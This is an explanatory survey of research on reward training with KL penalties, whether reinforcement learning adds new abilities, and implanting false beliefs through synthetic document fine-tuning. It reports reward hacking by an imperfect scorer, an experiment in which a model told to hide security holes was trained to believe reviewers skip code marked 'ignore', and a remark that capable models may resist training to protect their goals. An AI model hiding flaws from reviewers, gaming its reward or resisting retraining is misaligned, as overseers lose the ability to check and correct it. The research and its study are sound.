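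The same samples can be used to estimate the KL divergence. Repeating the calculation for many values of λ gives the reward–KL frontier, a curve showing the highest average reward possible at each amount of divergence. Maximising reward with a fixed KL penalty is equivalent to maximising it under a fixed limit on KL divergence, so the frontier also bounds the reward that methods without a penalty can reach.

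Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the estimates on two tasks. A Pythia model with one billion weights summarised Reddit posts, and a Zephyr model with seven billion answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. In both cases, the reward came from a second model trained on human preferences. They used 10,000 outputs per prompt for the final curves but found that about a thousand were enough for most of the range. Samples of ten or a hundred gave limits that were too low.

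Generating a thousand outputs per prompt takes a lot of computing, but the work can run in parallel and only has to be done once. A developer could do it before choosing a training method or any of its settings.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N attempts, is a simple alternative to training. It leaves the model's weights unchanged but changes the distribution of outputs the user receives, so that distribution also has a KL divergence from the base model's.

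For a pass-or-fail reward, best-of-N is exactly on the frontier if ties are broken at random, because it makes successes more common without changing their relative probabilities, just as tilting does. Raising a behaviour's probability from 1% to 90% takes 230 attempts per prompt, and raising it from one in a million to 90% takes 2.3 million.

A common formula for the divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N. For 230 attempts this gives 4.4 nats, but the true figure in the example is 3.8. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes cases in which the formula fails completely. In one, the true divergence levelled off until N reached about 10,000, when the best output began to appear.

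With graded scores, best-of-N is not exactly optimal because it uses only the ranking of the outputs. If two stories score 0.90 and 0.89, it always returns the higher-scoring one, whereas tilting would treat them almost equally. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes choosing one of the N outputs at random, with higher-scoring outputs more likely to be chosen, and shows that this can come close to the frontier even for small N.

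### How close real methods came

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared ordinary best-of-N (N up to 10,000) with three training methods. PPO and GRPO are forms of reward training, while DPO learns directly from pairs of answers that people have ranked. The table shows the largest gain in average reward within the range of divergence that the estimated frontier covers.

| Method | Zephyr, safety | Pythia, summaries |
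|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.187 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

The PPO figure for summaries leaves out two runs with gains of 0.212 and 0.214, which the researchers considered too noisy.

Best-of-N stayed close to the frontier at every divergence tested. At the upper end, the estimator makes this agreement almost inevitable. Its formula caps the estimated divergence at log n, which is 9.21 nats for 10,000 samples, and the safety frontier ends at 9.14. Near that end, almost all the weight falls on the highest-scoring sample for each prompt, so the estimated limit is roughly the score of the best of 10,000 outputs. Best-of-N achieves the same score when N is 10,000. The agreement at smaller divergences is better evidence that best-of-N is nearly optimal.

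The three training methods stayed well below the frontier throughout. Their largest gains were between 48% and 77% of the estimated limit, even after a search over training settings. PPO's largest gain on the safety task ranged from 0.92 to 2.08 depending on those settings.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues call the shortfall "a structural limitation" of these methods, but their experiments do not establish its cause. They suggest that training may use too few attempts per prompt or that the rewards may be badly scaled. DPO is also at a disadvantage because it never uses the scorer used to evaluate it.

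Best-of-N also has the advantage of scoring up to 10,000 outputs for every new prompt, while a trained model has to answer without the scorer. The frontier is calculated as if the probabilities for each prompt could be adjusted freely, but a real model uses the same weights for all prompts. Korbak and colleagues warn that the ideal distribution may be one that no setting of those weights can represent. Training may therefore be unable to remove part of the shortfall. Best-of-N is not a practical substitute for training at this scale, because each answer requires generating thousands of outputs.

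A developer can use the estimate as a ceiling on the reward gain, but not as a prediction of what a particular training run will achieve. Results from two tasks with small models are not enough to support a general rule about how far below the ceiling training will end up.

These results are compatible with those of Chang and colleagues, whose reward-trained model did much better than the best of 128 attempts. Best-of-128 has a divergence of at most 3.9 nats, and a trained model can move further than that. A method can be nearly optimal for a given divergence and still do worse than one that diverges more.

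### When the reward is wrong

The gains in the table are measured by the scorer, and a learned scorer only approximates what people care about, such as whether an answer is really safe. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call the score people would ideally use the gold reward, and the one used in training the proxy reward.

If the proxy scores an output e points too high, ideal training multiplies that output's probability by an extra factor of exp(e/λ) before rescaling. Rescaling cancels any error that is the same for every output, but errors that differ between outputs distort the probabilities exponentially more as the penalty λ shrinks.

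For example, suppose 1% of a model's stories have medium formality and correctly score 1. Another 0.1% are gibberish that the formality scorer wrongly gives 1.5. The rest score 0.

| λ | Medium-formality stories | Gibberish | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 2% | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 35% | 42% | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 94% | 1.47 |

The proxy score keeps rising as the penalty falls, but the share of stories the teacher wants rises and then collapses. This is called reward hacking, or overoptimisation. With an accurate scorer, λ = 0.1 would have produced medium-formality stories 99.6% of the time.

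The gap between the results of gold and proxy training can't exceed the range of the gold reward, so the teacher in the example can lose at most 1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say the gap grows exponentially with the error, which is true of the weights but not always of the gap.

Such errors can remain even if the scorer is trained perfectly. Scorers usually learn from pairs of answers that people have compared, and only the difference between the two scores affects the training. Suppose people compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding five points to every refusal then changes none of the score differences used in training, so the error cannot be detected from the data. At λ = 0.2, the extra five points would multiply the odds of a refusal by e²⁵, or about 70 billion.

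Averaging several scorers helps if their errors are independent. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as more scorers are averaged, the result approaches that of training on their common mean, and the typical error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of scorers. Averaging does not remove errors that all the scorers share, and shared errors are likely when the scorers start from the same base model.

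The covariance formula can also forecast the real gain from training on an imperfect reward:

real gain = Cov(gold reward, exp(proxy reward/λ) / Z)

Here Z is the average of exp(proxy reward/λ). The teacher could rate a sample of the base model's stories herself, score the same stories with the automatic scorer, and weight her own ratings by the scorer's exponentials. In the example, this gives a real gain of 0.34 at λ = 0.2, while the proxy score rises by 0.97. She could compare several scorers this way and reject the bad ones without training anything. (One term in the paper's written definition of the estimator swaps the two rewards. The proofs have them the right way round: the training reward belongs in the exponential.)

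This check is untested because the experiments measured every gain with the learned scorer and left out reward hacking. It also depends on the sample containing the outputs that the scorer wrongly rates highly. A sample of a thousand stories has a 37% chance of containing none of the gibberish in the example, and the forecast would then look excellent.

### Behaviours too rare to appear in the sample

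The same problem affects any rare behaviour, wanted or unwanted. A thousand samples have a 0.1% chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in a million outputs. If none of the samples receives a reward, the estimated gain is zero for every λ, because the method can only reweight those samples.

Wu and colleagues give a 95% confidence upper bound on the success rate after n failures and no successes, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For a thousand samples, the bound is 0.3%. Ideal training could raise a behaviour with that base rate to 31% at λ = 0.2, and to 98.5% at λ = 0.1. When the penalty is small, training could therefore succeed almost completely even if the forecast was zero.

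The number of samples limits how large a divergence can be estimated. Raising a one-in-a-million behaviour to 90% takes 12.1 nats, but a thousand samples can't produce an estimate above 6.9. Covering 12.1 nats would take at least 180,000 samples per prompt. The estimated frontiers for Zephyr and Pythia end at 9.14 and 7.96 nats, and the real ones may continue to higher rewards.

Training may produce behaviours that the forecast missed. A run that generates several million attempts will probably include a few one-in-a-million outputs, and each reward makes similar outputs slightly more likely in the next round. The same is true of texts that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

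### The budget is a choice

A forecast for λ = 0.2 is a limit only if the developer keeps λ at 0.2, and nothing about the model requires that value. Wu and colleagues describe the penalty as optional in reward training for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

A developer can also move a model far from the base model without removing the penalty. ProRL, one of the training recipes that Wu and colleagues study, periodically resets the reference model used to measure divergence. If each stage reached its ideal result at λ = 0.2 and the next stage started from that result, the log-odds of the target would rise by 5 per stage. A one-in-a-million behaviour would reach 0.015% after one stage, 2.2% after two and 77% after three. Real training may get stuck in the first stage if the behaviour never appears among the attempts. Researchers also disagree about whether long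 runs of this kind give models new abilities.

Developers limit the divergence to preserve the base model's other abilities, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat KL divergence as a rough measure of how much of those abilities remains. But the same number of nats can come from a harmless change or a damaging one. A model that begins every answer with a greeting it almost never used before may have diverged further than one that has started making arithmetic mistakes. Developers can use the frontier to find how much reward is attainable at a given divergence, but they need separate tests to find out what else has changed.

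## Whether reinforcement learning adds behaviours the base model lacks

In theory, reward training with a KL penalty only changes the probabilities of answers that the base model can already give. In practice, training adjusts one set of weights that is used for every prompt, so a success on one problem can change the answers to others. Researchers disagree about whether reward training only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent or also teaches it to solve problems it could not solve before. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer.

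### Pass@k

Accuracy on a single attempt can't settle the dispute, because it rises in both cases. Researchers therefore give each model many attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, usually averaged over a set of problems. For a problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 0.2% of attempts has about an 86% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts (pass@1,000). If training raises the success rate to 50%, pass@1 rises by almost 50 points but pass@1,000 rises by only about 14. A large gain in pass@k at high k therefore suggests that the base model rarely or never solved the problem.

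Since p is unknown, researchers generate n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the probability that a random selection of k answers includes at least one correct one. This is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two correct answers in 1,000, the estimated pass@100 is 19%.

### Where base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models of 7 to 32 billion weights, mostly from the Qwen 2.5 family, with versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning. The tasks were mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models did better when given one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics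 test, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

They also followed one training run, in which a 7-billion-weight Qwen model practised on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems.

| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
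| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can improve a model's pass@1 and worsen its pass@256 if it raises the success rate on some problems and lowers it on others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, which gives an average pass@256 of 92%. Training then raises one success rate to 90% and lowers the other to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls to 51%. Ideal reward training would never lower the success rate on any problem, so such losses come from real training departing from this ideal.

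Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k in mathematics. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of the problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American high-school competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning ability remains bounded by that of the base models.

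Their figures are less uniform than this conclusion suggests. When they compared six training algorithms on an easier test, all the trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts (pass@256), with 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. Three of the six also beat it on the new problems in the table, by at most 0.6 points. Differences this small are not evidence of new abilities, but they show that reward training does not always reduce pass@256.

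By contrast, a Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every value of k tested.

### Gains and losses question by question

An average score can hide that a model has become able to solve some problems and unable to solve others. Wu and colleagues, who coined the term "invisible leash" for the limit on reward training, compared results question by question and allowed thousands of attempts at most questions. Much of their evidence concerns ProRL, a method for unusually long reward training. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL's developers reported lasting gains on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, and plateaus on others.

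The ProRL models have 1.5 billion weights and were trained from a base model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved every puzzle with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL's success rate was 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it was 30%, compared with 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

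Of the 3,404 questions, 2,388 were solved by both the base model and the second version of ProRL. ProRL alone solved 48, of which 39 were outside mathematics, and the base model alone solved 175. Chance explains some of these differences. If each model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average and gets 8,192 attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the base model solves it and a 23% chance that only ProRL does. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain the gap between 175 and 48.

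In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trace the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two hard tests barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, mostly early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

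Updating the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on both hard tests. A refined version of this rule raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3% (from 16 problems to 19) and at least matched the base model on three other tests.

A model may have learned something new during reinforcement learning even if its pass@256 fell. The base model may also be able to solve a problem that appears newly solved, because a model with a 0.2% success rate fails all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

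Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the same kind of result. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with one billion weights through 13 training checkpoints. On school mathematics, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The starting pass@256 of 94.5% supports that reading for most of the problems, but researchers who think reinforcement learning adds new behaviours would predict the 2.4-point rise.

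### When every attempt fails

Most of these studies use GRPO or a close relative. It generates a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16, and compares them with each other. Each answer i with reward r_i gets an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and the update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less so. If one answer in 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.9 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The model then learns nothing from that problem's rewards, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out.

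At a success rate of 0.2%, about 3% of groups of 16 answers contain a success, compared with about 0.0016% at a rate of one in a million. A training step with 48 problems and 16 answers to each produces 768 answers, so on average there are one or two successes per step at the higher rate, but only one every 1,300 steps at the lower rate.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reward training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the model failed every attempt. The remedy was to use an easier task, increase the difficulty gradually, and check before training that some groups of attempts contained both successes and failures.

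This kind of standstill depends on comparing answers within a group. Chen and colleagues instead give each wrong answer a reward of −1 and do not subtract the group's average. When every answer in a group is wrong, the update still makes those answers less probable and shifts probability to answers the model has not tried, but it contains no information about which of those untried answers is correct.

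### Forecasting from the base model's successes

If reward training depends on the first success, a developer should be able to forecast the outcome by sampling from the base model. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tests this under controlled conditions with three models of one to two billion weights. The models had to apply a sequence of two to four operations to a five-digit string. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0.

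Qu fine-tuned six versions of each model. Some were trained on only the first operation and others on both. Some of each kind were also trained on 100 or 300 examples that combined the two operations. Each version attempted each of 150 test problems 64 times, both before and after the same reward training.

Nine of the 18 versions solved at least one test problem before reward training, and all nine improved. Of the nine that solved none, eight stayed at zero. The other, a Gemma model that had learned both operations separately, rose from zero to 48%, averaged over three runs. It could improve because, according to its logs, it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts before training. The 150 test problems were too few to reveal such a low success rate. A developer should therefore sample on a large number of the problems the model will practise on.

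Testing the individual skills gave a worse forecast. Two Qwen models carried out each operation almost perfectly but never combined them correctly, and reward training did not help. After seeing 100 examples of combined operations, one model solved 6% of the problems in a single attempt, and reward training raised this to 45%.

In several versions, training also taught the model to solve test problems it had failed 64 times. One Qwen model went from solving 53% of the problems within 64 attempts to solving 97%. Successes on practice problems carried over to other problems, and a calculation that treats each prompt separately would not account for this.

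### Ways to get a first success

When a base model never solves a task, the simplest remedy is to add easier problems to its training. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task of this kind. Partial rewards, incentives for varied answers and finer-grained credit assignment all failed. Once they mixed in easier versions of the task, the model eventually learned to solve the hard one with the same basic algorithm.

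Demonstrations give the model a solution to imitate. Cai and colleagues measured which problems a model could solve within 256 attempts (pass@256). They then fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond that limit, applied reward training, and repeated the cycle three times. For five models with seven or eight billion weights, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. The combination works, but part of the new ability came from the stronger model.

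In a second experiment, Clay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on a single AIME problem that it solved 4% of the time. A pass-or-fail reward raised this to 10%, and partial credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92%. Writing the partial-credit reward required knowing the solution, which makes it a form of teaching. A copy first trained to avoid the correct answer still never gave it, although it learned some of the intermediate steps.

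Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, provide stronger evidence that partial rewards can take a model far beyond its starting point. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen model with four billion weights failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, which puts its average success rate below about one in 4,000.

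Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Rewarding the model for the share of test cases its programs passed helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. Sun and colleagues then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps before its success rate climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. A developer who had stopped after 400 steps would have concluded that the task was out of reach.

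Partial rewards worked for Sun and colleagues but not for Prakash and Buvanesh, probably because such rewards help only if earning more of them brings the model closer to a complete solution.

An exploration bonus is an extra reward for answers unlike those the model has already tried. Theory shows its value most clearly, and also explains why it is hard to use.

### What the theory of coverage proves

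Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse how the work of finding good answers depends on the base model. They define the coverage coefficient as the largest factor by which the ideal trained model π* raises the probability of any answer y to any prompt x:

C = max π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

With a pass-or-fail reward and a small KL penalty, C is close to 1/p, which is roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the base model to get a good one by chance. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million answers, C is about a million.

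Their theorem covers any training method that can explore the model's answers only by drawing samples. Unless the method scores at least an eighth of all possible answers, the number of samples it needs in the worst case is at least a constant times the smallest of three quantities:

C, exp(1/(2λ)) and exp(λ²d/2)

Here λ is the KL penalty, rewards differ by at most 1, and d is the number of features through which training can change the model. In the proof, a single hidden answer earns a high reward. The method can find it only by drawing about C samples from the base model or by searching blindly through the possible settings of the d features.

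The theorem limits computation but implies much less about feedback. A method called XPO uses an exploration bonus, and the number of scored answers it needs does not depend on C. This would be valuable when people have to do the scoring, but nobody knows how to carry out XPO's updates efficiently in general. Foster and colleagues prove that a method cannot be efficient in both computation and feedback if it explores only through the successive models it trains. Their own algorithm instead draws many answers from the base model and requests scores only for those that differ enough from earlier ones. It needs few scores, and its running time grows polynomially with C.

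These results rest on the strong assumptions that training changes the model only through a fixed set of features, as if it adjusted only the last layer, and that such changes can produce the ideal model. They also assume that the training objective is the reward minus a KL penalty. The hard case in the proof has only one prompt, so there are no easier problems to learn from. The theorem therefore does not contradict the experiments in which easier problems allowed an otherwise hopeless run to succeed.

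If we further assume that the ideal model can be built up token by token in the same form, exploring in small steps replaces C with a coefficient for single tokens, which can be far smaller. For example, if an answer has 20 tokens and the base model gives each a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a million, but each step needs only a couple of tries.

### New combinations and new skills

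Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward training creates abilities by making the parts of a task more reliable. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. Raising the success rate on each step to 90%, perhaps through practice on shorter problems, raises the rate for the whole problem to about 35%. The base model could already do every step, but it almost never produced the complete solution.

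Experiments support this for new combinations of familiar skills. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models were trained on chains of three operations and tested on chains of two to eight. Reward training raised accuracy on unseen combinations by about 40 points on average over fine-tuning alone, a much larger gain than on familiar combinations. Results are weaker when a task needs an operation that training never included. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found little transfer from basic data-structure skills to a task that also required splitting sets of points.

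The difficulty of the practice problems matters too. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved results at 128 attempts per problem only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability. This may explain why Yue and colleagues, who used standard mathematics and programming tests, found little expansion in what models could do, while studies with invented puzzles found more.

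Studies of models' internals have not settled whether reinforcement learning adds new behaviours. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that training changes models along nearly straight lines, and takes this as evidence that it amplifies behaviours the base model already has. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that became active only during training, and concludes that training created them. Both inferences are indirect, because a model that changes along a straight line can still gain a new ability, and a feature that seems inactive in early tests may be one the model rarely uses.

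### Why small models do not set a ceiling

Most of the models in these experiments have between 1 and 14 billion weights, and the largest has 32 billion. Chen and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold at larger scales. Even if reward training never took a model beyond what its base model could do, a large base model may give a usable probability to solutions that a small one practically never produces.

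Results on the robot puzzles that Sun and colleagues invented depended heavily on the model. On families of medium difficulty, GPT-5 had some success, while the other models they compared solved almost none. Anyone who had tested only those other models might have concluded that language models could not solve these puzzles. The comparison does not show whether GPT-5's advantage came from its size, its pretraining or its reward training. No model solved the hardest families in these 2025 results, but later models might.

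## Training a model to believe something false

Reward training builds on the model's own attempts, so it can stall when none of them succeeds. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because the developer supplies the text the model learns from. It can therefore target behaviour that the base model practically never shows, such as treating a false statement as true. False beliefs make a good test of fine-tuning because a researcher can choose how far the false statement departs from what the model already learned, and can check the result by asking the model questions.

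Researchers have practical reasons for implanting false beliefs in a model. A developer might teach a model a useless recipe for a poison so that the model can't help a criminal make it, or train a model to believe that nobody is testing it and then watch how it behaves.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

The usual method trains a model on thousands of invented documents that treat the false claim as established. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, describe the steps:

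1. The researcher writes a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. In one example, bakers heat their ovens to 450°F (about 230°C) for a cake, instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C), and use frozen butter.
2. A language model summarises this description as a list of key facts. For each fact, it thinks of kinds of document that might mention it online, then of specific ideas for each kind.
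3. The same model writes several documents for each idea and revises them to make them more realistic and consistent.
4. The researcher fine-tunes the target model on about 40,000 of these documents, predicting each next token as in pretraining.

The documents look like web pages, not chats, so if the model later tells a user to preheat the oven to 450°F, it has carried the claim over to a new setting.

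Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. They ask it open questions about the topic and multiple-choice questions that offer the true and false versions. In the hardest test, the model reads full descriptions of both versions and reasons about which is more likely.

Researchers tried to make models, mainly Claude 3.5 Haiku, believe a dozen false claims. Training shifted the answers towards the false version for all kinds of claim, but scores on the hardest test were lower the more a claim contradicted what the model already knew. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, the model used that law to solve a physics problem, but it picked the real inverse square law when shown both.

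It is hard to say whether that model believes in the cube law. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a partial replication, argues that measurement is the core problem in this research, because models have "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies" instead of crisp beliefs. So whether a researcher has reached the target depends on which tendencies she needs. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a shallow belief was enough. They instructed a model to hide security holes in code and trained it to believe that human reviewers skip any code marked with an "ignore" comment. The model sometimes added these comments, which would reveal what it was doing, even though it recognised the claim as false when asked to consider it.

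### How deep an implanted belief goes

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of implanting 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a system prompt, the best of 20 that another model wrote to be as convincing as possible. The second was AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to replace one stored association with another. The third was document training, with 40,000 ordinary web pages mixed in so that the model would not bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

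They tested whether each belief generalised, whether it survived a challenge, and whether it looked like real knowledge inside the model. To test generalisation, they gave the model tasks that depend on the claim but don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and document training did well on these tasks, while AlphaEdit mostly failed.

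Slocum and colleagues challenged the model by telling it that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should reason from first principles. In another test, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. Models given the false claim in a prompt often gave it up, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the challenger. Longer reasoning also made little difference, at least up to 1,200 tokens in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

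Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's activations and predict whether it represents a statement as true. An ordinary probe classified most implanted claims as true, whether they were implanted by prompting or by training on documents. But the model abandoned prompted beliefs when challenged, so passing this probe is weak evidence of a deep belief.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then used a stricter probe to search for any direction in the activations that separated the false claims from the true ones, testing it each time on a claim it had not been trained on.

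| Kind of claim | Example | False claims that escaped the strict probe |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | All |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | None |
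| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | None |

A probe can detect a claim for reasons unrelated to disbelief. The invented documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe picked up on this. But the blatant errors were also the most fragile in the behavioural tests, and these results agree with Wang and colleagues' results on other models.

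### Plausibility as a forecast

If blatant errors are harder to implant, a developer might be able to forecast success from how plausible a claim is to the model before training. Slocum and colleagues tried two measures of this. The model's own rating of a claim on a scale from 1 to 10 was a weak predictor. The log-probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions before training was a better one. Across the 24 claims, it explained about 60% of the variation in most tests of belief after training. Predictions based on it would have errors about 37% smaller than guessing the average every time, compared with 9% smaller for the definition-fit measure of Casanova and colleagues.

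The forecast predicts the final level of belief, not how much training changes it, which makes it less impressive than it looks. The untrained model already preferred the false version of many recent events. Wang and colleagues explain that they chose surprising real events, such as a plane crash, so the version in which nothing dramatic happened seemed more likely. For such claims, a forecast of success is correct partly because training had little to change. Slocum and colleagues also tested their curve on the same 24 claims they had fitted it to.

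A smaller experiment seems to contradict the forecast. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, trained Llama models with three and eight billion weights on three false claims and used a probe to estimate how true the models considered other statements. Among statements related to the claims, the estimates that started out most extreme changed the most. The post presents this as evidence that strong priors do not protect a belief.

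The post's figures for the implanted claims themselves fit both findings. In the larger model, the probe's estimate for the cake claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, while a claim that the results of arithmetic depend on location rose from 0.40 to 0.94. A claim about a new dwarf planet started at 0.85 and also reached 0.94. The cake claim, the least plausible of the three, ended lowest but moved much further than the planet claim. In the smaller model, the least plausible claim moved furthest and still ended lowest. Low plausibility may therefore predict that a claim won't be fully implanted, but not that training will have little effect. The comparison covers only three claims, though, and the post used twice as many documents for the arithmetic claim as for the cake claim.

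The effect of plausibility also depends on the method. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted to avoid a separate training run for each claim. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about thousands of false claims, each preceded by its claim inside a special tag. They then put a new claim in the tag and questioned the model. An answer counted as belief only if it followed the claim without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of answers counted as belief rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

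Claims about recent events were the easiest to teach with ordinary document training but among the hardest with the new method. The model knew nothing else about these events, so it tended to attribute the claims to the prompt. A forecast based only on plausibility would have been wrong for these claims. The new method also produced weaker beliefs than ordinary document training when a user pushed back.

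### A belief that passes the tests but fails to guide later training

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a use for which passing these tests was not enough. It starts from the finding that a model which learns to cheat on programming tasks can start behaving badly in unrelated situations. A system prompt during training stating that cheating is acceptable in this case can prevent the spread. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from a belief, by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in tests.

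The model passed the belief tests by describing cheating favourably, defending this view in debates and approving of its own cheating. But when reward training then taught it to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale of bad behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. The prompt still protected against bad behaviour.

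When documents linked cheating to particular ethical views, the models did express those views after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training can add a new association but is less effective at overriding an existing one. This resembles the result for blatant errors, except that here the usual tests did not reveal the problem beforehand. The evidence comes from one model, with four or five training runs per condition, and a larger or different set of documents might work better.

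### Elasticity and the compression argument

Even a successful change may not last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They study alignment, which is training that makes a model behave as its developers intend, but their argument would apply to fine-tuning on any small dataset.

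Ji and colleagues start from the link between prediction and compression. A model that gives a text a probability p can store it in about −log₂ p bits, so a text with a probability of one in eight takes 3 bits and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. Training a model to predict a dataset is therefore equivalent to training it to compress that dataset. Ji and colleagues treat the pretraining and fine-tuning data as one collection that a model of limited size has to compress. Such a model saves the most space by capturing the patterns in the largest dataset.

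Ji and colleagues then consider training the model further on a small amount of new data. Under their assumptions, the model's fit to the fine-tuning data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, where k is the size of the pretraining dataset divided by the size of the fine-tuning dataset. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

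They call a model elastic if a simple operation with far less data than the original fine-tuning brings its behaviour back close to where it started. (This does not require the model to have aims, though Jose and Stastny note that increasingly capable models may also resist training to protect their existing goals.)

### Experiments on models drifting back

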